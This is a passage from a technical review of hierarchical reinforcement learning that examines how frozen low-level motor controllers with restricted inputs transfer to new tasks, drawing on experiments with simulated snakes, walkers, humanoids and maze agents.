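The low-level controller outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action. When it had learned the standard deviation during pre-training, Heess and colleagues reset the layer that produces it and retrained that layer on the new task. The rest of the controller stayed frozen, so the mean action for a given posture and command did not change.

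Some baselines were undivided policies, with and without memory, that learned each new task from scratch. Another reused an undivided network from pre-training and learned only a new input layer.

### Movement under random commands

Before any transfer, Heess and colleagues replaced the high-level controller with Gaussian noise, redrawn every ten steps. An untrained high-level controller sends similar commands, so the test shows how an agent will explore at the start of a new task.

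The simplest body was a six-link snake that swims by pushing against friction. With the command fixed at zero, it swam almost straight. Larger random commands made its paths more varied. Noise applied directly to the joints barely moved the snake, even with a standard deviation of 0.8 on actions that range from −1 to 1. The four-legged walker also covered far more ground under random commands than under random joint actions.

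Noise that changes at every step largely cancels out. The average of ten independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.25, whereas a command drawn once and held for ten steps still has a standard deviation of 0.8. The low-level controller also turns each command into coordinated movement of all the joints, which independent noise almost never produces.

An appendix to the 2016 paper partly separates the effect of holding the command over several steps from that of the trained controller. When the researchers redrew the command at every step, several snake controllers hardly responded to it at any strength and kept to their usual path. Holding the command therefore accounts for much of the variety in the snake's movement, while the swimming comes from the controller. The comparison covers only random movement, so it does not show whether a high-level controller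 that issues a command at every step would have learned the new tasks less well.

### Results for the three bodies

The new tasks had sparse rewards, and an agent had to move purposefully for a long time before it received any.

| Body | Pre-training task | New task | With the frozen controller | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | Swim to a target | Find a target that is visible only ahead | Solved | Failed |
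| Snake | Swim to a target | Swim through a canyon using a depth camera | Solved | Failed |
| Four-legged walker | Walk to a target | Reach a nearby target | Solved quickly | Satisfactory |
| Four-legged walker | Walk to a target | Reach a distant target | Solved quickly | Very little progress |
| Four-legged walker | Walk to a target | Move a ball into a goal | Scored from many starting positions | Failed |
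| Humanoid | Walk straight or in circles | Pass through a series of gates | Succeeded with some controllers | Failed |

The snake's high-level controller received the target's position only when the target was within 60 degrees of the direction the head was facing. The snake therefore had to learn to turn until the target came into view and then swim towards it. In the canyon, the high-level controller received a strip of ten depth pixels, and the reward came only at the exit.

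During pre-training, the walker's low-level controller had 34 inputs, including joint angles, contact sensors and the tilt of the torso. The high-level controller had the same inputs plus two numbers for the target's relative position, which the mask hid from the low-level controller. On the distant-target task, a policy trained from scratch made very little progress in 200,000 episodes. More random actions at the start and a reward for varied behaviour improved learning from scratch, but helped less as the distance to the target grew.

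The frozen controller also makes the search smaller. In a 600-step episode, a non-hierarchical policy for the walker chooses eight joint actions at each step, or 4,800 in total. The high-level controller chooses 60 commands of ten numbers each, and most of these commands keep the walker moving.

In the football task, the walker received reward only when the ball reached the goal zone. In a harder version, the ball could start farther from the goal than the walker, which then had to move away from the goal to get behind the ball. Learning was slower in this version and depended more on the starting conditions and the settings, but several agents learned to fetch the ball and score.

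These tasks are not equally good tests of hiding information from the low-level controller. Reaching a target is almost the same task as pre-training, but with a sparser reward. A low-level controller that received the target's position would probably have transferred to it too, because it would already have learned to walk there. Football is a harder test of generality, since where the walker should go keeps changing and is sometimes neither the ball nor the goal. But the agents that failed at football had no pre-training, so their failure does not show that a pre-trained, unmasked controller would also have failed.

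### Failures with the humanoid

The humanoid had 21 actuators and fell over easily, so staying upright was part of the task. During pre-training it walked straight ahead or followed a circle with a radius of five metres to the left or right. All three paths shared one low-level controller, but each had its own provisional high-level controller. The reward combined speed along the path, a bonus for staying upright, and penalties for effort and for leaving the circle.

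Under random commands, the trained controllers usually walked for hundreds of steps before falling. Stronger commands produced more varied paths but also more falls. With random joint actions, the humanoid fell without making any progress.

In the slalom transfer task, the humanoid had to walk through a series of gates, each appearing to the left or right of the previous one. It received a reward of 5 for each gate, and missing one ended the episode. Heess and colleagues obtained several good solutions, but the results depended heavily on which frozen controller they used, even among controllers with similar pre-training scores. With some controllers, only a few training runs produced a reliable solution. The poor solutions often failed at the start of an episode because they could not handle the random starting state.

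The reported curves may understate this problem because each one averages the five best high-level controllers from a search over settings. A designer who freezes a humanoid controller therefore cannot rely on its pre-training score to predict whether it will transfer. The researchers expected richer pre-training to produce more dependable controllers.

### Changing what the low-level controller receives

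Four years later, Tirumala and colleagues varied the low-level controller's inputs directly. They used the task in which a four-legged walker must push a box to one target and go to another. The agent and its default policy shared a low-level controller, and the default drew commands from N(0, 1). This design, described earlier, penalizes the agent only for its commands.

Low-level controllers with partial information learned faster than those with full information. As with undivided default policies, agents often got stuck after learning only to walk to their own target, and restricting the inputs helped them avoid this.

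The researchers then sent random commands to two trained controllers. The one with only proprioception moved the walker in various directions, while the one that also received the box's position made the walker approach the box and push it. A new high-level controller would therefore start from quite different behaviour in the two cases, so the mask affects how an agent explores as well as what it can do after training.

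This experiment changes the low-level controller's inputs while keeping the body, the task and the two-level structure the same, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of hiding information. But, as explained earlier, the penalty on commands has almost no effect if the low-level controller can solve the task alone. The agent with full information may therefore have learned slowly because it lost the benefit of the penalty, rather than because its skills were too specific. The experiment also did not test the controllers on a new task.

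### Transfer with a two-level default

Tirumala and colleagues tested reuse in separate experiments, with the hidden inputs fixed. They first compared one-level and two-level default policies during ordinary training on three tasks. Defaults with partial information sped up learning on all three, and the two-level version tended to do better on harder tasks, such as one in which a rolling ball had to push two boxes to two targets.

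The average divergence reported earlier was 2.64 from the two-level default and 11.35 from the flat one. If both figures are averages per step, then at a penalty weight of 0.01 the total penalty over a 400-step episode would be about 11 with the two-level default and 45 with the flat one, before discounting. That weight was the highest the researchers tried on the task with one box and one target, where the reward for delivering the box was 60. An agent with the flat default would therefore have a much stronger incentive to give up on the task, unless the designer lowered the weight, which would also reduce the default's influence.

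In the transfer tests, the researchers froze the pretrained default and trained a new high-level controller. In one test, a walker that had learned to push a box to a single target had to push it to whichever of three targets was the goal. In the other, a ball that had learned to push two boxes to separate targets had to bring them together. Reusing the two-level default made learning much faster on both tasks. The researchers attributed its advantage over a flat default to direct reuse. The new agent starts with the old low-level controller, whereas an agent with a flat default has to relearn the same movements under the influence of the penalty.

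The flat default slowed learning on the task of bringing the boxes together. Some of the flat defaults came from training runs that did poorly on the original task, and transfer improved when the researchers discarded them. The comparison on this task therefore partly reflects how well each default had learned the original one. It also doesn't show whether hiding information helps, because the flat and two-level defaults received the same restricted information.

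The reverse transfer, which keeps the high-level controller and replaces the low-level one, also worked. In 2019, Tirumala and colleagues took a high-level controller that used camera images and moved it from a walker with eight actuators to one with twelve. The new low-level controller learned best when they combined the old high-level controller with the penalty on commands.

### When freezing prevents the right movement

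In 2020, Tirumala and colleagues tested what happens when a new task requires a movement that no command to the frozen controller produces. Their four-legged walker had learned to reach one of three targets on open ground. On the new task, it had to run along a straight corridor and jump across a gap that varied in length but was always in the same place. The reward at each step was the walker's forward speed.

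The walker could cross small gaps by walking normally, but with the frozen shared controller it could not reliably cross larger ones, whatever commands the controller received. In another version, the old controller served only as the default, and the agent trained a separate low-level controller that learned to jump gaps of every length. This agent reached a higher final score.

The penalty for such a new movement can be small. If a jump lasts 20 steps and departs from the default by 5 nats at each step, a penalty weight of 0.001 gives a total penalty of 0.1, which a small gain in forward speed can offset.

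A 2019 humanoid experiment shows the same problem more starkly. Tirumala and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk forwards, backwards, left or right at a fixed speed, changing direction halfway through each episode. From this behaviour, they learned a default policy with an internal command. On a new task with a sparse reward for reaching a target, the default policy made learning much faster when it served only as the reference for the penalty. When they froze the policy's lower level and trained a new high-level controller to send commands to that level, the agent did not learn the task well.

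Both versions reused the same kind of pretrained model, so the failure does not mean that pre-training was useless. The researchers suspected that the new task required turns the learned commands could not easily produce. The 2016 humanoid, by contrast, had practised walking in circles before the slalom. The 2019 result was exploratory, but it suggests that a goal-free skill can be useful as a guide yet too limited to be the agent's only way of moving.

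Soft options can relax the constraint for a set of separate skills. *Multitask Soft Option Learning* (Igl, Gambardella and colleagues, 2019) gives each task its own version of every option and penalises these versions for departing from a shared default. An option can therefore change to suit a new task without overwriting the shared version. This resembles the separate controllers in the gap experiment, except that the agent selects from a set of options instead of sending a continuous command.

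Wulfmeier, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) used a related design in *Compositional Transfer in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their high-level controller received the task's identity and chose among low-level controllers that did not receive it and were shared across all tasks. In a week-long experiment, a physical robot arm learned to stack blocks with less data and better final performance than competing methods. The result shows that task-blind controllers can work outside simulation, but the experiment tested the design as a whole and did not measure how much hiding the task helped.

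### General and specific skills

A frozen controller may be able to produce the right movement but also so many others that a new high-level controller takes a long time to find it. Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues studied this trade-off with a two-legged walker in *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021). The high-level controller's commands set targets for parts of the body, such as torso height or left foot position.

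Each skill controls one or more of five features: forward position, torso height, torso rotation and the position of each foot. This gives 2⁵ − 1, or 31, possible skills. One network learned all 31 in an empty environment by practising random targets over short periods. It received reward for moving closer to the target and none from any later task. The low-level controller received proprioception, the selected features and their targets. Only the higher levels received information about obstacles or balls.

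The researchers then trained a separate high-level controller for each skill on seven tasks:

- jumping over hurdles;
- ducking under bars;
- a course that alternates hurdles and bars;
- climbing and descending stairs;
- crossing gaps;
- kicking a ball at a goal in a wall;
- balancing a pole.

No single skill was best on every task. Controlling the torso without the feet worked well on most of them but poorly on the gaps and the ball task, where control of the feet was crucial. The most general skill, which controlled all five features, made some progress on every task but usually did worse than a more specific one.

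Gehring and colleagues therefore added a third level that chooses which features to control as the task proceeds. On the stairs, it mostly controlled the torso going up and used the right foot for balance going down. The table gives average returns after 7.5 million training samples. The best single skill is the one that performed best on each task when the researchers tried them all.

| Task | No hierarchy | Most general skill | Best single skill | Three levels |
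|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 2.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Bars | −0.1 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| Hurdles and bars | 0.0 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Stairs | 5.0 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Gaps | 0.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| Ball | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pole | 867 | 790 | 868 | 876 |

The three-level agent did at least as well as the most general skill on every task, although some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the ball task, five of the nine runs with the most general skill scored nothing. On the gaps task, two of the nine three-level runs also failed.

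The pole task gives a constant reward while the pole stays up, so the agent receives a signal from the start. An agent without a hierarchy came within about 1% of the best result and did somewhat better than an agent using the most general skill. Frozen skills therefore brought little advantage where the reward was easy to find.

Results with a humanoid were also mixed. The most general skill and the three-level agent both learned well on the hurdles, the stairs and the pole, but neither made significant progress on the gaps or the ball task. The sample counts for these tasks exclude pre-training, which took about three days on two graphics processors for the two-legged walker. Pre-training is most worthwhile when a designer reuses the same skills on many tasks.

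A low-level controller can thus be too specific or too general for a task even if it receives no information about that task. In these experiments, the mask stayed the same and the difference came from the choice of command. A command that controls only the torso rules out precise foot movements as completely as a missing input could.

### Exploration as an explanation

If hierarchy helps mainly when rewards are sparse, its benefit may come from better exploration. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested agents that use subgoals or options. According to Tirumala and colleagues, the experiments showed that better exploration accounts for most of these methods' advantage.

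The results for frozen controllers fit this explanation well. Given random commands, the snake swims towards places that might contain a reward before its new high-level controller has learned anything. An agent trained from scratch fails on the same task, even after a long run, because it never finds a reward to learn from. The four-legged walker also benefits less from a frozen controller when the target is nearby.

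Nachum and colleagues also proposed a method that improves exploration by switching between several policies during training, without learning a high-level policy. Gehring and colleagues included it as a baseline. Among the methods without pre-training, it had the highest average return on the bars, the course with hurdles and bars, and the stairs, but most of its runs earned no positive return. On the stairs it averaged 7.4, compared with 17.2 for the three-level agent.

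Two other hierarchical methods reached many states on the hurdles, bars and stairs but earned lower returns than the three-level agent. One trained both levels together on the task, and the other learned skills in advance by training them to produce distinguishable outcomes. Exploration helps only if the agent can repeat and refine what it finds, and a dependable low-level controller may make both easier.

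Hiding information from the low-level controller can change how an agent explores, so hiding and exploration are compatible explanations. As evidence, random commands made one walker wander and another push a box. But a controller can explore well even if it receives the goal. Holding commands for several steps or training on varied tasks could also produce coherent movement, and Heess and colleagues did both while hiding the goal.

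### Which experiments isolate hiding

Heess and colleagues acknowledged that they had not separated the effects of their design choices. They left this to future work and said the role of time scales in particular needed more study. Their baseline with a pretrained undivided network controls for pre-training, but it had no separate levels, slower commands or hidden inputs, so any of these could explain a difference between it and the two-level agent.

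| Experiment | Low-level inputs varied | Tested on a new task | Main difference between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heess and colleagues, three bodies | No | Yes | Pre-training, hierarchy, time scale and hiding together |
| Tirumala and colleagues (2020), one box and two targets | Yes | No | Inputs of the low-level controller |
| Tirumala and colleagues (2020), transfer with boxes | No | Yes | One-level or two-level default |
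| Tirumala and colleagues (2020), gap | No | Yes | Frozen or adaptable low-level controller |
| Gehring and colleagues, two-legged walker | No | Yes | Body features that the command controls |

Only the second row isolates the effect of the low-level controller's inputs, and it covers learning speed on a single task. The experiments with new tasks show that low-level controllers without goal information can be reused successfully, and the gap experiment shows where freezing them fails. None of these experiments compares a frozen controller that received the goal during pre-training with one that did not.

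This comparison is hard to set up because an unmasked controller would still need a target position as input on the football task, and the experimenter would have to decide what to supply. Supplying the ball's position would send the walker straight there, even when it should first go around behind the ball. A constant value might be unlike any input from the controller's training. If the new high-level controller chose the value, the old goal input would become part of the command, and the low-level controller would no longer differ much from a masked one.

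Galashov and colleagues ran the closest transfer test described so far. They reused three default policies, and the default with the box's position helped more than the one without it. These defaults only penalized the agent for departing from them, so it could still do so when they were wrong. The agent cannot depart from a frozen low-level controller, so missing or misleading inputs to that controller do more harm.

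## Low-level skills learned from recorded behaviour

The low-level controllers described so far learned by trial and error. Researchers can also train one to reproduce recorded behaviour, such as motion capture of people or logs of a robot's past actions. A recording often has no reward or stated goal, so there may be no target location to hide from the low-level controller. Instead, the controller does not see the rest of the recording.

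During training, an additional module, the encoder, turns the next short stretch of the recording into a command. The low-level controller, usually called the decoder in this work, receives the command and the current state of the body, and has to reproduce the recorded action. A person in mid-stride may be about to turn left or right, and of the decoder's two inputs, only the command indicates which. A new task has no recorded future to encode, so after training the designer replaces the encoder with a new high-level controller that sends the commands.

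The mask is therefore a necessity here. A decoder that relied on the recorded future could not run on a new task at all.

A low-level controller trained on thousands of recorded human movements may transfer to new tasks because the movements were varied and well executed, rather than because its inputs were restricted. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that change the controller's inputs while keeping the recordings fixed, and few researchers have run them.

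### Compressing thousands of movements into one controller

Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018), in *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*, used a public motion capture database with more than 2,000 clips of over 100 people. They cut selected clips into about 3,000 snippets, each roughly two to six seconds long. Just over half the snippets showed walking, running, jumping or turning, and most of the others showed hand movements while standing.

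Motion capture records poses but not the joint actions that produce them. A separate policy therefore learned to perform each short snippet through reinforcement learning, with reward for matching the recorded poses on a simulated humanoid. This produced 2,707 expert policies for training.

Each expert then ran 100 times with random noise added to its actions, and the action it would have taken without the noise was logged. The data therefore include states slightly off the intended path and the expert's correction for each.

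Finally, they trained the encoder and decoder on these data by supervised learning. The encoder receives the previous command and the body's states from the current step to five steps ahead, written xₜ. It outputs a distribution q over a command of 60 numbers. The decoder π receives the current state s and the command z. Training maximises

E[ Σₜ ( log π(aₜ|sₜ,zₜ) − β log( q(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,xₜ) / p(zₜ|zₜ₋₁) ) ) ].

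The first term is larger when the decoder reproduces the expert's action more accurately. The second term penalises commands, as in the two-level agents, with weight β. By default, p is the autoregressive rule described earlier, with φ = 0.95.

The value of β determines how much detail about the future is worth sending. Joint actions range from −1 to 1, and the decoder's output has a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in one joint lowers the first term by 0.5 nats. With β = 0.1, removing that error improves the objective if it adds less than 5 nats to the divergence between commands. With β = 0.001, the limit rises to 500 nats, so the encoder can give each snippet its own remote region of the command space.

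To test the result, Merel and colleagues encoded an expert's trajectory as a sequence of commands and had the decoder carry it out without correcting the commands. A fixed sequence of joint actions almost always fails after a small disturbance, but the decoder could follow a fixed sequence of commands, so it had learned to keep the body stable on its own. A β of 0.1 gave the best imitation. Imitation was worse when the command was reduced to 20 numbers or when the default ignored the previous command.

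On some movements outside the training set, the decoder scored less than half as well as the expert. Searching directly for better commands raised the median score on these movements from 43% of the expert's to 78%. The decoder could therefore perform many movements for which the encoder had not produced good commands. This is encouraging for reusing the decoder without the encoder.

### Vision at the high level only

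Merel and colleagues then connected the decoder to new high-level controllers, which sent a new command at every step. One learned from only a sparse reward to reach a target that kept moving to a new place. Another made the humanoid match a changing speed by walking, jogging or running. The humanoid could also reach targets over bumpy ground that the agent could not observe.

The last task was an obstacle course with gaps to jump. The high-level controller received images from the humanoid's viewpoint, while the decoder received only the body's state and the command. The agent learned to clear the gaps, so the high-level controller could trigger jumps at the right time using only the command. The frozen four-legged walker described earlier could not reliably cross large gaps, but it had learned only to walk to targets, whereas the human recordings included jumping. The bodies and training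 methods also differed, but the contrast suggests that the skills a decoder can produce depend heavily on its training data.

One comparison on the moving-target task used decoders that had learned from the same experts with the same inputs, but with different values of β. A stronger penalty made the humanoid less likely to fall at the start, when the new high-level controller was still untrained. It also led to faster learning and better final performance than β = 0.001. Good data cannot explain the difference, since all the decoders had the same data. The penalty probably made exploration easier for the new controller, as in the two-level agents. The comparison supports limiting the information in the command, but it does not test the mask on the decoder.

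### From motion capture to team football

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of decoder as the bottom layer of a much larger system. Simulated humanoids with 56 controllable joints play two against two. Training had three stages.

In the first, the researchers trained a decoder on about 105 minutes of motion capture from scripted football scenes. The actors used a ball, but the recordings did not track it. The researchers then kept the decoder fixed, and all later learning took place in its 60-dimensional command space.

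In the second stage, separate agents learned four drills by reinforcement learning: following a moving target, dribbling a ball along with a moving target, shooting, and kicking a ball to a distant target. The researchers distilled the best agent for each drill into a default policy that received no information about the target. In the third stage, new agents learned to play matches while a KL penalty pulled them towards these four default policies.

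| Module | Main inputs | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level controller | Body state, command | Ball, goals, other players |
| Expert for a drill | Body state, the drill's target, the ball where there is one | Nothing the drill requires |
| Default for following | Body state | Target |
| Defaults for dribbling and kicking to a target | Body state, ball | Target |
| Default for shooting | Body state, ball | Position of the goal |
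| Football player | Body state, ball, goals, partial view of other players | The teammate's own observations and actions |

The choice of inputs follows the box-pushing experiments, where hiding the target but not the box worked best. As the theory predicts, each default learned the average of the expert's behaviour over many targets. The dribbling default, for example, favours keeping the ball close but does not favour any particular direction.

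A player cannot dribble and shoot at the same moment, so separate penalties for departing from each default would conflict. Liu and colleagues instead measured the divergence from a weighted mixture of the four. The mixture's probability for any command is at least βᵢ times that of default i, where βᵢ is now the weight of that default. Therefore

KL( π ‖ Σⱼ βⱼμⱼ ) ≤ KL( π ‖ μᵢ ) + log(1/βᵢ).

With equal weights, a player that exactly matches the shooting default has a divergence of at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, however far it is from the other three defaults. The researchers trained populations of 16 players and repeatedly replaced weak players with altered copies of stronger ones, which also adjusted the weights and other training settings automatically.

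Training took six weeks and ran for 80 billion simulation steps of 30 milliseconds each, or about 76 years of simulated time. After six hours of training, the players recovered from 80% of their falls. During the first day, teammates tended to crowd around the ball. Later they spread out, and when either was within two metres of the ball, the other was farther away more than 85% of the time. About 6% of touches became passes of at least five metres. In a test where a pass to a teammate on one wing should help, players kicked towards the correct wing 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the coordination was modest.

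Liu and colleagues also trained players without the four defaults, keeping the low-level controller and the additional rewards for moving towards the ball and sending it towards the goal. In two of three runs, the players crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. In the third, they learned to run but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. A decoder trained on human movement therefore did not guarantee human-like play, because a high-level controller can combine its commands in odd ways. Players that had the defaults but were rewarded only for goals also did very poorly, and could not get up after a fall.

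These results show that the drill defaults mattered, but not why. Removing the defaults takes away both everything the agents learned in the drills and the restricted form in which the players received it. None of the variants used defaults that could observe the drill's target.

### Skills as fixed sequences of actions

The football decoder always receives the state of the body, but the decoder in SPiRL, a method from Pertsch and colleagues, receives only the command. A skill in SPiRL is a sequence of H actions. The encoder compresses a recorded sequence into a command, and the decoder reconstructs the sequence from that command. The high-level controller picks a new skill after all H actions have run.

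The learned default predicts likely skills from the current state, which the decoder does not receive. If a robot arm is holding a kettle, for instance, the default can assign a higher probability to lifting than to sweeping. Training minimises the divergence of the default from the encoder's distribution over skills for the recorded sequences, which makes the default cover all the skills recorded in similar situations. On a new task, the high-level controller incurs a KL penalty for departing from the default.

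Pertsch and colleagues tested transfer on three simulated tasks with sparse rewards.

| Task | Recorded behaviour | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85,000 routes through small random mazes | Reach a goal in a larger maze |
| Block stacking | 37,000 sequences with five blocks | Stack as many of eleven blocks as possible |
| Kitchen | 400 sequences of a person operating a robot arm | Complete several steps in an unseen order |

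SPiRL learned these tasks, but an agent with the same kind of skills and no learned default did not perform well, nor did an agent with a default over single actions instead of skills. The recordings were therefore not enough by themselves, because an agent with a large library of skills still has to find the useful ones. The learning curves average only three runs.

Giving the decoder the current state as well made reinforcement learning on the new tasks less stable, even though the skills came from the same recordings. This is limited evidence for withholding an input from the decoder. A decoder with the state can react to events during a skill, but it can also meet states on the new task that the recordings never contained. Either change might have caused the instability.

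A decoder that does not take the body's state as input would not suit a humanoid, which falls over if it is slightly disturbed while executing a fixed sequence of actions. A robot arm with a fixed base does not have this problem.

Later work kept the basic design and changed how agents use the skills. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) lists several successors. SkiLD adds guidance from demonstrations of the new task, and FIST learns from only a few demonstrations. ASPiRe weights separate defaults learned from different datasets, and SkiMo predicts the outcome of each skill so that the agent can plan.

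Knowing the task can also help a designer find the skills that do not depend on it. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings labelled only with the overall task. Its method, LOKI, learns a set of reference vectors linked to the tasks. It classes a moment of behaviour as task-specific if it lies close to its own task's vector, and as shared if it is roughly equally far from several. LOKI groups the shared segments into reusable skills and treats the rest as not transferable. The model that refines the segments has a default over skills that receives both the task label and the state. Zhu and colleagues report that a simulated robot could combine the resulting skills to solve a kitchen task absent from the recordings. This suggests that a default can receive the task label without making every skill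 specific to one task, though LOKI also used the label to sort the skills.

### A default that depends on the body

PULSE (Luo et al., 2024) brings a state-dependent default to humanoid control. Depending on the state of the body, it can favour another stride when the humanoid is running or getting up when it is lying on the floor. The default of Merel and colleagues depends only on the previous command, so if that command is the same, it makes the same prediction in both cases.

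*Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant, PULSE-X. A policy first learns to imitate a large collection of motion capture frame by frame. An encoder and decoder then learn from this policy by DAgger, in which the student controls the body and the teacher supplies the correct action for each state the student reaches. The encoder receives the body's state and the motion to imitate, while the decoder receives only the body's state and the encoder's command.

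PULSE-X imitated the training motions with a success rate of 99.5% in one simulator and 99.6% in another. The compression into commands therefore lost very little, but the system had already practised these motions, so the rates do not measure how well it transfers. For new tasks, PULSE-X supplied the movements of a humanoid that learns from visual input, with the same division of labour as in the earlier obstacle course.

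*Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) argues that training by reconstruction, as in PULSE, can make randomly sampled commands less reliable. The encoder uses only some parts of the command space, so a command sampled from elsewhere may produce poor movement even if reconstruction is accurate. The paper instead places all commands on a sphere and distils a controller into that space, aiming to make every sampled command usable.

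### Frozen skills in unfamiliar mazes

*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) reports the most direct recent test, in which skills learned from recordings made in one maze were reused in others. Its method, USB+ATR, uses the data to select which parts of the state the skills should receive.

The method first learns a map of states in which similar actions correspond to similar directions. Each skill earns reward for moving the agent in one direction on this map. The method then learns a second representation, β(s), which places two states close together if the same action would move the agent in the same way from both. Comparing states by what happens next is called bisimulation. The low-level controller receives only β(s) and the command.

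A four-legged agent with the same posture in two distant corridors of a maze moves similarly when it applies the same torques, so the representation β(s) is similar in both places. The representation therefore keeps the agent's posture and largely discards its location. Unlike a fixed proprioceptive mask, it could also keep information about a nearby wall, because a wall changes the effect of an action.

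Abbasfar and colleagues froze the skills, then used reinforcement learning with sparse rewards to train a new high-level controller in each new maze. They compared USB+ATR with two other ways of learning skills. OPAL learns skills by copying recorded action sequences. HILP uses a map on which the distance between two states represents the number of steps between them, and rewards skills for travelling in different directions on it. HILP's low-level controller receives the full state.

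There are three kinds of recordings. The "navigate" data come from a competent but noisy expert, the "stitch" data contain shorter trajectories, and the "explore" data are of very low quality but cover much of the maze. The table gives success rates averaged over three new layouts and five runs in each.

| Body | Recordings | Maze size | OPAL | HILP | USB+ATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Navigate | Medium | 0% | 40% | 91% |
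| Point | Navigate | Large | 31% | 44% | 100% |
| Point | Stitch | Medium | 2% | 11% | 76% |
| Point | Stitch | Large | 20% | 29% | 82% |
| Four-legged | Navigate | Medium | 99% | 58% | 92% |
| Four-legged | Navigate | Large | 89% | 45% | 84% |
| Four-legged | Stitch | Medium | 99% | 59% | 88% |
| Four-legged | Stitch | Large | 98% | 65% | 79% |
| Four-legged | Explore | Medium | 2% | 79% | 85% |
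| Four-legged | Explore | Large | 0% | 93% | 52% |
| Average | | | 44% | 52% | 83% |

A flat policy, which learned each maze without skills, never succeeded more than about 2% of the time, so reusing skills clearly helped, as it had in the earlier experiments with frozen controllers.

The averages overstate USB+ATR's lead on the four-legged body. OPAL did better in all four cases with navigate or stitch data, so copying good recordings was enough for transfer without β(s). OPAL performed far worse with the explore data, which contained little worth copying. Abbasfar and colleagues also tuned several settings specific to their method while leaving most of OPAL's and HILP's at their existing values, which may have favoured USB+ATR.

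In a second test, agents entered new mazes without further learning and planned a route from a sample of 50,000 states. With the four-legged agent, USB+ATR succeeded in 67% of attempts on average, compared with 26% for the best of five other methods. Two of those methods did better than USB+ATR with the point agent, whose position alone is enough for planning. A person also steered the four-legged agent through an unfamiliar maze using arrow keys assigned to four of the learned skills.

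### Same recordings, different inputs

Abbasfar and colleagues nearly separated the effect of inputs from that of data in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method at a time. All the variants learned from the navigate recordings of the four-legged body in the large maze. Each row below gives the map that defined the skills' rewards, the skills' inputs, and the success rates.

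| Map for the rewards | Input to the skills | New goals, same maze | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP's map | Full state | 72% | 45% |
| Action-aware map | Full state | 58% | 25% |
| Action-aware map | β(s) | 66% | 84% |
| Raw state | β(s) learned from raw state | 44% | 28% |
| HILP's map | β(s) learned from HILP's map | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows use the same recordings and rewards but differ in what input the skills receive. Restricting the input changed success by nine points in the familiar maze, which is within the experiment's uncertainty, but raised it from 25% to 84% in new mazes. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, because a skill that depends on location receives misleading input once the walls have moved.

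The result is stronger evidence for restricting inputs than any of the motion capture studies provide, but it covers only one body and one set of recordings. β(s) also reorganises the information it keeps, so part of the gain may come from a more convenient input rather than from removing location. The ablation does not include a simpler variant that removes the agent's coordinates by hand and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Letting training choose what to discard is also risky. In the last row, β(s) was useless because it was built on HILP's map, which does not give the same action a consistent direction. Even with the right map, success in new mazes fell from 84% to 59% when a much smaller model, with about ten times the error, replaced the one that predicts the effects of actions.

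In the main experiment, each method's results depended heavily on the recordings. Switching from navigate to explore data in the large maze lowered OPAL from 89% to 0% and USB+ATR from 84% to 52%. HILP rose from 45% to 93%, even though its skills still received the full state, including location. This is probably because the explore data cover so much of the maze that a skill cannot rely on a few well-travelled routes. Broad recordings can therefore partly replace a mask, and in this case the unrestricted skills transferred better than the restricted ones.

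## How much information to withhold

Restricting the information that the maze skills received helped with some recordings but not others. The best amount to withhold therefore varies, and a designer usually has to choose it before knowing the next task.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Salter and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between expressivity and transferability. A default policy with more inputs can capture more of the agent's behaviour, but more of those inputs may change on a new task. They give a theorem for each side and test the trade-off in two simulated domains.

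### Why more inputs mean more shift

Suppose a default policy receives the inputs h, and the designer is considering a further input u. Let p be the distribution of these inputs during training and q their distribution on the new task. Each joint distribution is a product, p(h,u) = p(h) p(u|h), so the logarithm of the ratio p/q splits into two parts. Averaging both parts over p gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

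KL( p(h,u) ‖ q(h,u) ) = KL( p(h) ‖ q(h) ) + E_{p(h)}[ KL( p(u|h) ‖ q(u|h) ) ].

The last term cannot be negative, so removing an input never increases the covariate shift, which is the first theorem.

Suppose a walker trains in an arena of 16 squares and visits them equally often. The new arena has 64 squares, including the original 16, and the walker again visits them equally often. If its postures have the same distribution everywhere, a default that receives only posture has no shift. If the default also receives the walker's position, the shift is log₂(64/16), or 2 bits.

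The theorem bounds the change in the inputs, not the loss of performance. A network that has learned to ignore position acts the same in both arenas despite the 2-bit change in its inputs. A much smaller change can greatly reduce performance if it affects an input the network relies on heavily.

The KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the new inputs are. Three quarters of the squares in the larger arena never occurred in training, yet the divergence is only 2 bits because Salter and colleagues put the training distribution first. Swapping the two distributions would make it infinite. The inequality holds in either order, but neither value predicts how badly a particular network will behave.

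### What an extra input adds

The second theorem concerns how well the default can imitate the agent's policy. Let b stand for everything the agent's policy receives, including h and u. In this notation, the printed theorem is

E_{u∼π₀(u|h)}[ KL( π(·|b) ‖ π₀(·|h,u) ) ] ≤ KL( π(·|b) ‖ π₀(·|h) ).

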